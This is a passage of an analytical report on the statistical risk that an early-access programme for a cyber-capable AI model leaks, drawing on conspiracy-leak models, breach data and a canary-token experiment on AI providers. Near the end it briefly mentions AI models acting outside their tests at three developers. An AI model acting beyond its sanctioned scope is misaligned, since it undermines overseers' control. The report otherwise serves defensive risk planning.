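The actual exposure is uncertain. Mosk notes that the launch partners were already using the model in March, but even if all 12 had started on 1 March, this would add only 1.2 recipient-years. The time newcomers took to meet the security requirements probably matters more. If they took six weeks on average, the exposure falls to about 60 recipient-years and the risk to 45 per cent. It is therefore better to count from the date accounts start working than from the date of the announcement.

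A pool can also grow a little every week. Grimes models this by adding researchers to his public health conspiracy in step with the number of scientific papers on COVID-19. The chance of exposure then reaches 50 per cent after 50 weeks instead of 171, and 95 per cent after 97 weeks instead of 740. The newcomers add little risk at first but later account for most of it, as in the Glasswing example.

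Anyone who uses his formula for an early-access programme should use short units of time. He calculates the group's combined weekly rate as 1 − (1 − p)^n, while the formula above multiplies the individual rate by n. The two results are almost equal with weekly figures, as long as a leak in any one week is unlikely. With yearly figures, his version would give 200 recipients a risk of 58 per cent instead of 86.

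### How much of a head start survives

Growth also affects how long defenders can expect to stay ahead. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between defenders who patch flaws and attackers who exploit them. An AI developer gives its new model to the defenders immediately and decides how many weeks the attackers must wait for it. For Mythos Preview, the best wait in the paper's main example is 24 weeks.

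They warn against reading this as a precise duration. They estimated how quickly each side works by having a language model answer as five different security experts, and they could not base the harm from delay on public data. A more important limitation for leak risk is that the model has no parameter for a leak rate, and its attackers never get the new AI early.

At the assumed rate of 1 per cent, the risk of a leak over 168 days is 5 per cent with 12 recipients, 21 per cent with 50 and 60 per cent with 200. If the head start ends with the first leak, its average length is (1 − exp(−nrT)) / (nr), which is the chance of still having no leak, added up over every day of the wait. Defenders could expect a head start of about 163 days with 12 recipients, 150 with 50 and 110 with 200.

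These averages are probably too pessimistic, because one leaked account does not give every attacker the new model, and the developer may be able to close the account. But the 110-day average covers very different outcomes, and some programmes with 200 recipients would have a leak in the first week.

### Low risk and high risk

While the risk is low, doubling the number of recipients nearly doubles it. Going from 12 to 24 recipients, for example, raises the risk over three months from 3.0 to 5.8 per cent. Multiplying recipients, rate and time gives almost the same answer as the exponential formula, overstating the risk by about a tenth at most when the expected number of leaks is 0.2 or less.

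When the chance of a first leak is already high, doubling the number of recipients has a much smaller effect on it. Going from 200 to 400 recipients raises the risk over a year from 86 to 98 per cent, because most programmes with 200 would have had a leak anyway. The 13th recipient adds 0.88 percentage points to the yearly risk, while the 201st adds 0.13.

A developer could conclude from this that admitting more recipients to a large programme adds almost no risk. CERT/CC makes a similar point about telling service providers about a flaw early. It says that at some point so many people know that a leak is certain, and "you might as well go public". That is sound advice for a single finding, because a second leak of the same details does little further harm.

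The chance of a first leak is a poor guide for a programme that keeps finding new flaws. Each new recipient adds 0.01 expected leaks a year, however many recipients there already are, and each leak may expose a different flaw or give a different attacker a working account. Going from 200 recipients to 400 raises the chance of at least one leak in a year by only 12 percentage points, but it raises the chance of three or more from 32 per cent to 76 per cent.

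The figures for repeated leaks are less reliable than those for the first leak. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* describes models in which the whole system fails as soon as one part does, so later events don't affect the result. After a real first leak, the developer might close accounts and tighten its rules, which would make a second less likely, or other attackers might copy the method before the developer acts.

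The formula also treats all leaks as equally harmful. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security firm Exabeam, said the Glasswing expansion meant "a larger blast radius if controls fail", according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*. If he is right, a larger programme has more leaks and each does more damage, so expected harm grows faster than the number of recipients.

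### When the programme becomes a better-known target

The leak rate itself may rise as a programme grows, because more attackers learn about it from the news and recipients accumulate findings worth stealing. Mosk notes that most of the serious flaws Glasswing's partners found in the first month were still undisclosed. An intruder who broke into a partner in May could have found much more than one who broke in on the first day.

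Suppose that publicity about the June expansion doubled every Glasswing member's leak rate from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The rate would still be 1 per cent for the 7.7 recipient-years before the expansion, but 2 per cent for the 69.2 afterwards. Expected leaks would rise from 0.77 to 1.46, and the chance of at least one leak over the 26 weeks would rise from 54 to 77 per cent.

In this situation, the risk no longer depends on exposure alone. If the leak rate per recipient is twice as high in programmes with 200 recipients as in programmes with 50, then 200 recipients for three months carry a 63 per cent risk of a leak, while 50 for a year, with the same exposure, carry a 39 per cent risk. Over a full year, four times as many recipients produce eight times as many expected leaks. Each newcomer adds its own risk and makes attacks on existing members more likely, so judging applicants only by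 their own security would understate the risk they add.

The rate can also rise even if no recipients join. NIST's *Weibull* covers rates that change steadily over time. The expected number of leaks is then the average rate multiplied by the exposure. If 50 recipients each have a rate that climbs evenly from zero to 2 per cent over a year, the average is 1 per cent and the risk for the year is 39 per cent, as before. But the risk is 12 per cent in the first six months and 31 per cent in the next six, whereas a constant rate would give 22 per cent in each. If the rate keeps climbing at the same pace, the risk in the second year is 78 per cent.

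If a developer expanded such a programme because it had seen no leaks in the first six months, it would be adding recipients just as each one was becoming more likely to leak.

The rate can fall as well, if recipients improve their security or close unused accounts. Halving the rate reduces expected leaks as much as halving the number of recipients, and nobody has to lose access. If stricter login rules cut the rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, a programme could grow from 200 recipients to 400 and still expect two leaks a year.

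## Can a leak rate be estimated from past secrets?

Past secrets give only a very wide range for the leak rate. The best-known estimates, based on three government secrets that got out, range from about 4 to about 245 leaks a year per million insiders. For a programme with 5,000 account holders, that means a chance of a leak in half a year of between 1 and 46 per cent. Official counts of leaked classified information fall within this range, but they measure something slightly different.

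### Grimes's three cases

David Robert Grimes made these estimates five years before his COVID-19 paper, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that faking the Moon landings, for example, would have required far too many people to keep quiet. He assumed that a leak by any one insider, deliberate or accidental, ends the secret. If N people know it and each has a chance p of leaking it in a year, then:

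chance of exposure within t years = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes uses 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one leak in a given year, as the whole group's yearly leak rate, or hazard.

To find a realistic p, he looked at three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the NSA was spying on internet users through a programme called PRISM. Peter Buxtun revealed in 1972 that the US Public Health Service had been withholding penicillin from African-American men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study. Frederic Whitehurst revealed in 1998 that the FBI's forensic laboratory had produced unsound evidence for years.

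| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each secret came out. For PRISM, a 50 per cent chance after six years requires a yearly rate of 0.693/6, or 0.1155, because exp(−0.693) is one half. The chance that all 30,000 people stay silent for a year is then 1 − 0.1155, or 0.8845. The chance that a given person stays silent for a year is the 30,000th root of that number, 0.9999959, so the chance that they leak is 0.0000041. That is about one leak per 244,000 person-years.

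He then applied the lowest of the three estimates to conspiracy theories. On that estimate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent chance of exposure, but only about 250 could keep one for 50 years with the same risk.

### The correction

The original paper miscalculated the risk when the number of insiders changed over time. Grimes calculated it as if the only people who had ever known the secret were those left at the end. In one of his examples, 5,000 people share a secret and half of them drop out every ten years. The calculated chance that the secret had leaked rose to 12 per cent after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because a leak can't be undone. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out the mistake within three days of publication, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*.

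In March, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the group's rate over the whole period, as the calculation for Glasswing's growing pool did above. With the new formula, the chance in his example is about 20 per cent after 14 years and keeps rising towards 30 per cent. The three estimates of p did not change, because he had assumed a constant number of insiders for each.

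The correction also changed a figure for one-off secrets whose keepers gradually die. In the original paper, the risk of exposure passed 5 per cent at around 650 people, and the correction raised this to 1,328. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new one covers only the first ten years and the old one had no time limit. Over the same period, the corrected formula gives a higher risk of exposure than the original.

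A developer could make the same mistake with an early-access programme. Closing half the accounts roughly halves the risk of future leaks but cannot lower the chance that something has already leaked.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are too few and that all three secrets came out. A sample that excludes secrets that held makes people look more likely to leak than they are. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can correct for this, because nobody knows how many secrets have held. Grimes conceded the bias might exist but expected his generous headcounts to outweigh it.

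Those headcounts are the weakest part of the estimates. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM are the NSA's entire staff, and Robbins suspects that only hundreds of them, or even tens, worked on the programme. If 300 people knew about it, the same calculation gives a p of 0.00041, a hundred times higher. The 6,700 for Tuskegee is a recent count of officers in the whole Public Health Service, not just the division that ran the study. For the FBI, Grimes counted 500 forensic staff, but only 28 people did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal, and using that number would give a p of 0.0044.

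Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts, which make p as low as possible, to show that big conspiracies would fail even if people were very good at keeping secrets. That makes sense for his argument, but a developer needs to know how high the leak rate might be, so his low estimate is a poor planning figure.

The estimates also depend on how the years are counted. He counted six years for the FBI case because Whitehurst began writing to his superiors about the problems in 1992. Counting from the laboratory's founding in 1932 would lower p to 0.000021. For Tuskegee, it is hard to say what the secret was. As Hagen notes, the researchers published their results in medical journals while keeping the patients uninformed. The 25 years measure how long it took for an objection to attract public attention, which has little to do with how well 6,700 people could keep a secret.

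Hagen also discusses an argument by another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three people who exposed the secrets was a conspirator. Whitehurst reported misconduct he had taken no part in, Buxtun learned of the study through his job, and Snowden was a contractor who discovered what the NSA was doing. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly reply that all three were at least inside the institutions. But the number of people in a position to stumble on a secret may depend little on the size of the institution. At a Glasswing partner, a tester who has no account but reads the bug tracker is in much the same position as Buxtun.

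Even with perfect headcounts, the estimates would be very uncertain, because when a secret comes out is partly luck. If exactly 30,000 people kept PRISM secret for six years, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the leak rate would run from 0.00000014 to 0.00002. Luck probably does not explain the whole sixtyfold gap between the highest and lowest estimates, because a gap that wide would arise only about 7 per cent of the time if all three groups had the same true rate. More likely, the groups differed or Grimes miscounted them.

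In the discussion under nmrqip's comment, Robbins objected that nobody could extract a general value of p from so little data. Chris Bauch, who edited the paper for the journal, replied that three estimates were better than none. Both were right, provided readers treat the estimates as a range.

### What they imply for 5,000 account holders

Anthropic's limits on users allow Glasswing's members roughly 5,000 account holders in total. At the low rate, the expected number of leaks in half a year is 5,000 × 0.0000041 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the risk of at least one leak is about 1 per cent. At the high rate, the expected number is 0.61 and the risk is 46 per cent.

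Grimes's own formula gives only 30 per cent at the high rate. At that rate, 5,000 people should leak 1.23 times a year on average, but some years would have several leaks and others none. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 71 per cent, and Grimes uses this probability, 0.71, as the group's yearly rate instead of 1.23. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, his formula limits the risk of exposure within a year to 1 − exp(−1), or 63 per cent, however many people know the secret.

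This limit comes from counting in years, not from how people behave. In his COVID-19 paper, Grimes counts in weeks and estimates that 886,640 drug-company employees have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret within 11 weeks. With the same people and almost the same p, his yearly formula takes 37 weeks to reach 50 per cent.

The yearly version also doesn't work for secrets that come out in less than about eight months. The group's rate would have to be above 1 to give a 50 per cent chance of a leak by then, so no value of p fits. This rules out estimating a rate from a 90-day embargo that failed. Multiplying the number of people by the individual rate avoids both problems, and it would have changed Grimes's three estimates by at most 6 per cent.

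### Counts of classified and commercial leaks

A better estimate would draw on many secrets, a known number of insiders and a complete count of leaks. US government records come closest. Federal agencies send the Justice Department reports, called referrals, about leaks of classified information that may be crimes. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that tracks government secrecy, published the yearly totals for 2009 to 2015, which range from 18 to 55.

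There were 46 referrals in 2012. The Federation's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* reports that 4,917,751 people held security clearances that October, which gives 9.4 reported leaks per million people per year. The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021) reports 71 referrals in 2019. That October, 2,949,756 people had access to classified information, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The 2019 rate is therefore 24 per million, or 17 per million if the count includes the 1.3 million people who had passed the checks but did not have access at the time.

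These rates are two to six times Grimes's lowest estimate and at most a tenth of his highest. They cover leaks of any secret, while his estimates cover leaks of one particular secret. That makes them more useful to a developer whose programme keeps producing findings, because it has many secrets to protect. But the rates may be too low for such a programme, since many people with a clearance presumably seldom see anything a reporter would want.

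The number of referrals also depends on how keen officials are to report leaks, so it is a poor measure of the leak rate. The average rose from 39 a year under President Obama to 104 in President Trump's first two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). Much of the jump came from old cases. In the ten years before 2017, the CIA sent 93 per cent of its referrals in the same year that it opened a file on the leak, but in 2017 it did so for only 41 per cent, The Intercept found. David Laufman, who supervised media-leak investigations at the Justice Department until early 2018, said that the surge also brought a higher share of weak referrals. By 2020 the total had fallen to 55, according to a letter from the Department of Justice.

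Each referral counts as one, however much information leaked. The NSA made two referrals on the day in June 2013 when the Guardian published its first story from Snowden's documents. Counting leaks from early-access programmes would have the same problem, because a stolen report on one flaw and a copied database of a thousand flaws would each count as one leak.

Identifying the leaker is also hard. The records list the agency that produced the secret, but a former CIA official told The Intercept that many leaks of CIA material were thought to come from the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the agency. The Justice Department told Congress that the most common gap in referrals was that they did not identify everyone with authorised access, the Federation of American Scientists reports. When the FBI had enough information to investigate, it identified suspects in about half of the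 cases. It closed 85 investigations into leaks to the media between September 2001 and February 2008 without a prosecution, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If investigators with legal powers often cannot find the source, a developer may struggle to tell which of several partners leaked a finding they all held.

Companies publish much less. In a 2018 memo, Apple warned staff that it had caught 29 leakers in 2017, 12 of whom were arrested, according to Fortune's *Apple Warns Employees to Stop Leaking Information to Media* (2018). The memo leaked to Bloomberg (CNN, 2018). If we assume that 100,000 people worked with Apple's secrets, 29 leakers would be a rate of 0.00029 per person per year, slightly above Grimes's highest estimate. Meta dismissed roughly 20 employees in 2025 for sharing confidential information and told Quartz that it expected to dismiss more. Neither company's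 figure includes leakers who weren't caught.

| Basis of the rate | Leaks per person per year | Risk for 5,000 people over half a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grimes, PRISM | 0.0000041 | 1% |
| US referrals, 2012 | 0.0000094 | 2% |
| US referrals, 2019 | 0.000024 | 6% |
| Grimes, FBI forensics | 0.000245 | 46% |
| Apple, assuming 100,000 insiders | 0.00029 | 52% |

The commercial figure is probably a better guide to ordinary software companies than the government ones. Robbins notes that two of Grimes's cases come from law enforcement and the security services, where secrecy is part of the job and the penalties for breaking it are extreme. A browser engineer has no training in secrecy and would usually risk only their job. On the other hand, fans and reporters want to know about the next iPhone, while hardly anyone outside the industry wants to read about an unpatched router flaw.

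### Leaks that these rates leave out

These figures all concern insiders who talk or make mistakes, and Grimes explicitly excludes exposure by outsiders. Outsiders may be the main danger for a cyber tool, and their success depends more on a recipient's defences than on whether its employees can keep a secret.

Suppose 200 recipients have 5,000 account holders in total. Account holders leaking at Grimes's lowest rate would cause 0.02 leaks a year, while thieves who broke into each recipient once in a hundred years on average would cause 2. A developer that relied on Grimes's rate would be planning for about a hundredth of the risk.

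Legal compulsion does not depend on loyalty at all, because a mandatory disclosure law applies however discreet a company's employees are.

The motives differ as well. Whitehurst, Buxtun and Snowden all exposed something they thought was wrong. An engineer helping to repair a browser has less reason to blow the whistle, which might make deliberate leaks rarer than in Grimes's cases. But he could sell a finding to a broker, who would pay for it only as long as it stayed secret. It is unclear how these two differences balance out.

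A leak to a broker or a spy would probably never appear in data like these, because the secrets Grimes studied ended when the public learned of them, and a leak usually has to reach the press before it becomes a media-leak referral. Hagen points out that even public confessions often fail to convince anyone that a conspiracy took place, but a thief who steals proof-of-concept code doesn't need to persuade others, because he can run it and see whether it works.

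### What a quiet programme can prove

A developer could instead estimate the leak rate from its own programme. Glasswing's exposure over its first 26 weeks was about 77 recipient-years, and no leak through a partner has become public from that time. If each recipient leaked at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing no leak in 77 recipient-years would be exp(−77r). That chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3.9 per cent a year, which is the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the leak rate. When no leak has occurred, this limit is about 3 divided by the exposure, which statisticians call the rule of three.

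The absence of known leaks by partners rules out rates above about 4 per cent per recipient a year. That limit is not very reassuring, because at 3.9 per cent, 200 recipients would produce nearly eight leaks a year. If the newcomers took six weeks to get their accounts, the exposure falls from 77 to about 60 recipient-years and the limit rises to 5 per cent. The April access to Mythos Preview is not counted here because it went through a contractor. Counting it as a partner's leak would raise the limit for 77 recipient-years to about 6 per cent.

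Ruling out an annual leak rate above 1 per cent per recipient would take 300 recipient-years without a leak, or 18 months with 200 recipients. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent with the same number of recipients would take 15 years, by which time the recipients, the models and the attackers would all have changed.

The record is also too short to test Grimes's estimates. If each recipient has 25 account holders, 77 recipient-years are 1,925 person-years. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.0016 leaks per person per year, more than six times his highest estimate. Ruling out that estimate would take almost two and a half years without a leak among 5,000 account holders, and ruling out his lowest would take 147 years.

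These calculations assume that somebody notices every leak. If people notice only one leak in four, the limit rises from 3.9 per cent to 16 per cent. Nobody knows what share of leaks people notice for findings and cyber tools, but it is probably lowest for leaks caused by the most skilful thieves.

Late discovery has a similar effect. The April access took two weeks to become public. If every leak took three months to be discovered, a clean record at the October merger would cover only the programme's first 13 weeks. Those weeks contain about 27 recipient-years, enough to rule out rates above 11 per cent.

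Better monitoring can make a programme look worse for a while. If a developer used to notice one leak in four and now notices three in four, its count triples even though the recipients leak no more than before.

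## What if recipients differ in security or fail together?

A few weak recipients can cause most of a programme's leak risk. For example, ten careless recipients out of 200 can account for more than half of the expected leaks. Recipients can also fail together, for example because they use the same supplier. A leak is then less likely in a given year, but a single break-in can expose every recipient. The formula for cumulative leak risk used so far leaves out both effects.

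### When some recipients are weaker

Unequal rates are easy to handle, because the rates of independent recipients add up. If the recipients have leak rates r1, r2 and so on up to rn, then:

cumulative leak risk = 1 − exp(−(r1 + r2 + ... + rn) × T)

Suppose 190 recipients with strong security each leak at a rate of 0.2 per cent a year, and ten with weak security each leak at 5 per cent. The 190 contribute 0.38 expected leaks a year and the ten contribute 0.5, or 57 per cent of the total. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 59 per cent. Removing the ten weak recipients would lower it to 32 per cent, while removing ten strong ones would lower it only to 58 per cent. The ten weak recipients add as many expected leaks as another 250 strong ones would.

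A developer that cannot tell which recipients are weak may learn something from the first leak. The ten weak recipients make up only 5 per cent of the pool, but there is a 57 per cent chance that the first leak comes from one of them. Expelling whoever leaked first would remove 3.3 per cent of expected future leaks on average, more than six times as much as expelling a member at random. A first half-year without leaks is less informative, because the ten weak recipients have a 78 per cent chance of getting through it without a single leak.

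### Does size predict break-ins?

Nobody can observe a leak rate directly, so a developer has to judge applicants by things it can see, such as their number of staff or their security maturity (how consistently they keep up basic protections like patching and secure logins).

Large companies each suffer far more break-ins than small ones. Claims Journal (2020) reported an estimate by the Cyentia Institute, a cyber risk research firm, that each of the 250 highest-revenue US companies had about a 50 per cent chance of a data breach in a given year. For small and medium-sized companies the chance was 2 per cent. Converted into rates, that is 0.69 breaches a year against 0.02, a ratio of about 34. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) found 620 times as many incidents per company among the largest corporations as among smaller businesses. The two comparisons group companies differently, which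 probably explains much of the gap between the ratios.

Averages across large companies also hide large differences in risk. According to Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insight Study 20/20*, just over 60 per cent of the Fortune 1000, the thousand US companies with the highest revenue, had at least one incident in a decade. If all of them had the same constant rate, each would have had about a 9 per cent chance of an incident each year, far below the 50 per cent estimated for the top 250.

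Other statistics seem to show the opposite, but they count claims or breaches, and there are far more small companies than large ones. A developer deciding whether to admit a particular company needs the rate per company, which these counts don't provide. Companies with revenue below $2 billion made 98 per cent of the 10,402 cyber-insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 in NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025). Small and medium-sized businesses account for 7,152 of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026).

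The data also omit incidents that went unnoticed or unreported. Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including firms that investigate break-ins, police forces and insurers, and its latest edition covers October 2024 to November 2025. Cyentia's 2020 estimates used records from Advisen, an insurance analytics company. Its 2025 edition covers incidents from 2008 to 2024 and received funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to Cyentia Institute's *Gov-Sponsored Study* (2025). A bank with a security team and a regulator is more likely to notice and report an incident than a twelve-person software company, so the true difference between large and small companies is probably smaller than the recorded one.

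### From a break-in to a leak

Not every break-in at a recipient causes a leak. If every one did, ten of the largest US companies would together have about seven leaks a year. Most intruders into a large company presumably get into a payroll system or a sales database and don't reach the few hundred people who handle findings.

A very large company has about 34 times as many break-ins a year as a small foundation (0.69 against 0.02), but its leak rate need not be 34 times as high, because the share of break-ins that reach the findings can also differ. Suppose, using invented shares, that one in 50 break-ins at the company reaches its findings, while half of those at the foundation do because it keeps everything on one server. The leak rates would then be similar, at 1.4 per cent a year for the company and 1 per cent for the foundation. If the company let findings spread through its ordinary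 bug tracker and one break-in in ten reached them, its rate would rise to 6.9 per cent.

Much of the evidence on how intruders get in suggests that the maturity of an organisation's security matters. Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon's full report as saying that many attacks are opportunistic and have little to do with the victim's industry or revenue. Attackers instead used stolen credentials (38 per cent) or unpatched devices at the edge of victims' networks (29 per cent). Many organisations are slow to close such openings. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, down from 38 per cent the year before, and that the median time to a complete fix was 43 days.

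The security firm Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65 per cent had exposed passwords, access keys or similar secrets on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025). Of the companies that had not leaked, the one with the largest presence on GitHub had 28 members and 60 public code collections. Every company with a larger presence had therefore exposed something, as one would expect if size matters. But a small presence did not rule out a leak, since one company had exposed secrets with only 14 members on the site and no public code collections.

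Size and maturity probably both matter, at different stages. A larger organisation has more laptops, accounts and suppliers through which an intruder can get in. Its security maturity then determines how long those openings last and whether the intruder can move from one of them to the findings. These figures don't compare companies of the same size but different maturity, so they cannot show which is the better predictor. Maturity has a practical advantage for a developer because an applicant can improve it.

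### Different sectors leak in different ways

A recipient's sector also affects who is likely to cause a leak. The table uses Verizon's figures for confirmed breaches in sectors that developers draw recipients from.

| Sector | Confirmed breaches | Involving insiders | Motivated by espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 597 | 3% | 71% |
| Public administration | 2,410 | 44% | 33% |
| Information, including software | 1,099 | 11% | 16% |
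| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 5% | 15% |
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 12% | 3% |
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 19% | 2% |

Utilities stand out because spies were behind most of their breaches, and 68 per cent of the breaches exposed data that Verizon classes as "secrets". Government offices have an unusually large problem with their own staff, much of it letters and messages sent to the wrong address. OpenAI's subsidised programme for water companies and local governments therefore brings in two different risks. A water company may need help to keep out a foreign intelligence service, while a town hall may mainly need a system that stops employees from emailing a finding to the wrong person.

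Verizon warns that differences between industries can also reflect reporting rules, outside scrutiny and sample size. Its percentages describe the breaches that happened, so they do not show that a utility suffers more breaches than a bank.

### An attacker who looks for the weakest recipient

Adding up recipients' leak rates works well for accidents, which can happen at any recipient. But a thief who needs only one working account will prefer to target the recipient with the worst defences.

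Suppose 2 per cent of the organisations eligible for a programme have weak security and the developer cannot tell which. If the developer admits n eligible organisations at random, the chance that at least one is weak is 1 − 0.98^n. Suppose also that an attacker makes one attempt, which has a 50 per cent chance of success against a weak recipient and a 1 per cent chance against any other.

| Recipients | Chance that the pool contains a weak one | Success if the attacker picks a recipient at random | Success if the attacker finds the weakest |
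|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 2% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% | 32% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% | 49% |

The size of the pool does not affect the chance that a single attack on a randomly chosen recipient succeeds. An attacker who can find the weakest recipient is four times as likely to succeed against a pool of 200 as against a pool of 12. Adding recipients beyond 200 barely increases that chance, because the pool almost certainly contains a weak one already.

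Screening applicants helps, but a large pool needs very good screening. The pool of 12 has a 22 per cent chance of including a weak member. To match that with 200 recipients, the developer would have to turn away about 94 of every 100 weak applicants. A questionnaire that applicants fill in themselves is unlikely to achieve that.

The last column assumes that the attacker knows who the members are and how well each one defends itself. Glasswing's unpublished member list makes members harder to identify, though a company may reveal its membership in a press release or job advertisement. A developer can also limit what an attacker gains from the easiest break-in by giving weakly defended recipients only the findings in their own software.

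### Why the weakest member may stay weak

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian compared systems in which everyone's efforts add up with systems that are only as reliable as their least careful member. In his model, adding members makes the first kind more reliable and the second kind less reliable. In the second kind, the member with the least to gain from being careful, relative to what it costs, sets the standard for everybody, and the others gain nothing by doing more.

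An early-access programme combines both situations, because software repair work adds up across recipients while secrecy depends heavily on the weakest of them. Varian's model does not fit exactly, since careful recipients can still leak by accident. In the example of 190 strong and ten weak recipients, the strong ones cause 43 per cent of expected leaks, so extra care on their part would still reduce the risk.

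His argument does explain why a weak recipient may see no reason to improve. Suppose a foundation could halve its leak rate by spending $50,000 a year on security. This would reduce expected annual losses by $5,000 for the foundation and by $200,000 for people who use other organisations' software. The spending is worthwhile overall, but the foundation would lose $45,000 a year. A developer can change that by paying for the improvement or making it a condition of access. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment could help if some of the money goes towards protecting what recipients hold.

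### When recipients fail together

A shared cause is one weakness that can make several recipients leak together. Suppose there is a chance s that a shared cause makes all n recipients leak in a given year, and each recipient also has a chance a of leaking on its own. Then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − a)^n

The table applies this to 200 recipients that each have about a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year.

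| Where each recipient's 1 per cent comes from | Chance of any leak | Chance that all 200 leak together | Expected number of recipients that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely its own weaknesses | 87% | Practically zero | 2 |
| Half its own, half one shared cause | 63% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Entirely one shared cause | 1% | 1% | 2 |

The expected number of leaking recipients is two in every row, but the rows differ in how the leaks are spread over time. If recipients leak independently, a few leak in most years. If all the leaks have one cause, all 200 recipients leak in an average of one year in 100, and none leak in the other years.

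Whether separate or shared failures are worse depends on what the recipients hold. If all 200 have the same finding, one leak gives it away and further leaks add little harm, so a 1 per cent chance that they all leak together is much better than an 87 per cent chance that at least one leaks. If each recipient holds different findings about its own code, a shared failure could expose them all at once, and maintainers would have to race attackers to fix hundreds of flaws.

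A developer could spread recipients over several suppliers. With 20 suppliers serving ten recipients each, and a 1 per cent chance of a break-in at each supplier in a year, the annual chance of any leak rises from 1 to 18 per cent, but each break-in exposes only ten recipients. Whether that is better again depends on whether the recipients hold the same secrets. Moving everyone to a supplier with better security helps whether or not they do.

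The weak recipients may share a contractor. If one contractor runs the computer systems of all ten weak members of the earlier pool, and is the source of each member's entire 5 per cent annual risk of a leak, the chance of any leak in a year falls from 59 to 35 per cent. But there is now about a 5 per cent chance each year that all ten leak at once.

Shared causes also make a clean record less reassuring. Glasswing accumulated its 77 recipient-years without a known leak through a partner in only 26 weeks. A supplier that all the partners used throughout was therefore observed for only half a year, however many partners there were. For that supplier, the rule of three gives an upper limit of six break-ins a year, which rules out almost nothing. Adding recipients adds observation time only for weaknesses they don't share.

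### Suppliers as a shared cause

Third parties, such as suppliers, played a part in 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, and in 55 per cent of those at small and medium-sized businesses. The overall share had already doubled from 15 to 30 per cent in the previous edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

This does not mean that 48 per cent of leak risk comes from shared causes, because a breach can involve a third party and still have only one victim. For example, thieves might enter a clinic through its billing company and touch none of the company's other clients. Extreme incidents that do hit many organisations have a median cost of $90 million, according to Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, which also finds that attacks through suppliers caused the largest losses.

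Suppliers can also be slow to improve. Verizon found that only 23 per cent of third parties had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems. Many of those weaknesses would still be open when a 90-day embargo ended.

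AI developers also share suppliers. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that one outside testing firm was involved in incidents at all three companies. The incidents involved AI models acting outside their tests and were not leaks, but they suggest that a single mistake at a shared supplier could affect all three competitors. A count of recipients leaves out this firm, as well as the contractor through which outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April.

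Recipients can also share access providers and laws. Glasswing's members reach the model through Anthropic or one of three cloud companies, so a flaw in one login system could expose many accounts. A mandatory disclosure law can apply to every recipient in a country at once.

### The Dragos experiment

A recent experiment shows how one supplier can expose many secrets. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security firm Dragos, led a team that put traceable bait into nearly two million prompts sent to AI models. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three break-ins at AI providers, theft of prompts, and privacy settings that providers ignored.

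The bait consisted of canary tokens. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty Amazon cloud account, none of which existed anywhere else. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore sent each secret only once, to one provider. If anyone later opened the address or tried the key, the team knew which request had leaked and which provider had received it.

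Many AI services pass prompts on to other companies, so the team also had to trace where its requests went. It used error messages and requests for images to map about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which passed through a system it could not identify. To find out which reseller was responsible for a leak, the team sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watched which secrets someone later used.

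The experiment ran from July to November 2026 and found that at least three hosting companies had been compromised. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred Amazon keys. They tested some within hours and later used them to make tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. They also tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense and created their own accounts so they could return. Some of the stolen prompts had never reached a model because the provider had rejected them, so Moore concluded that someone was copying the traffic as it entered the provider's systems. According to Under30CEO, none of the three companies knew of the problem until Dragos told them.

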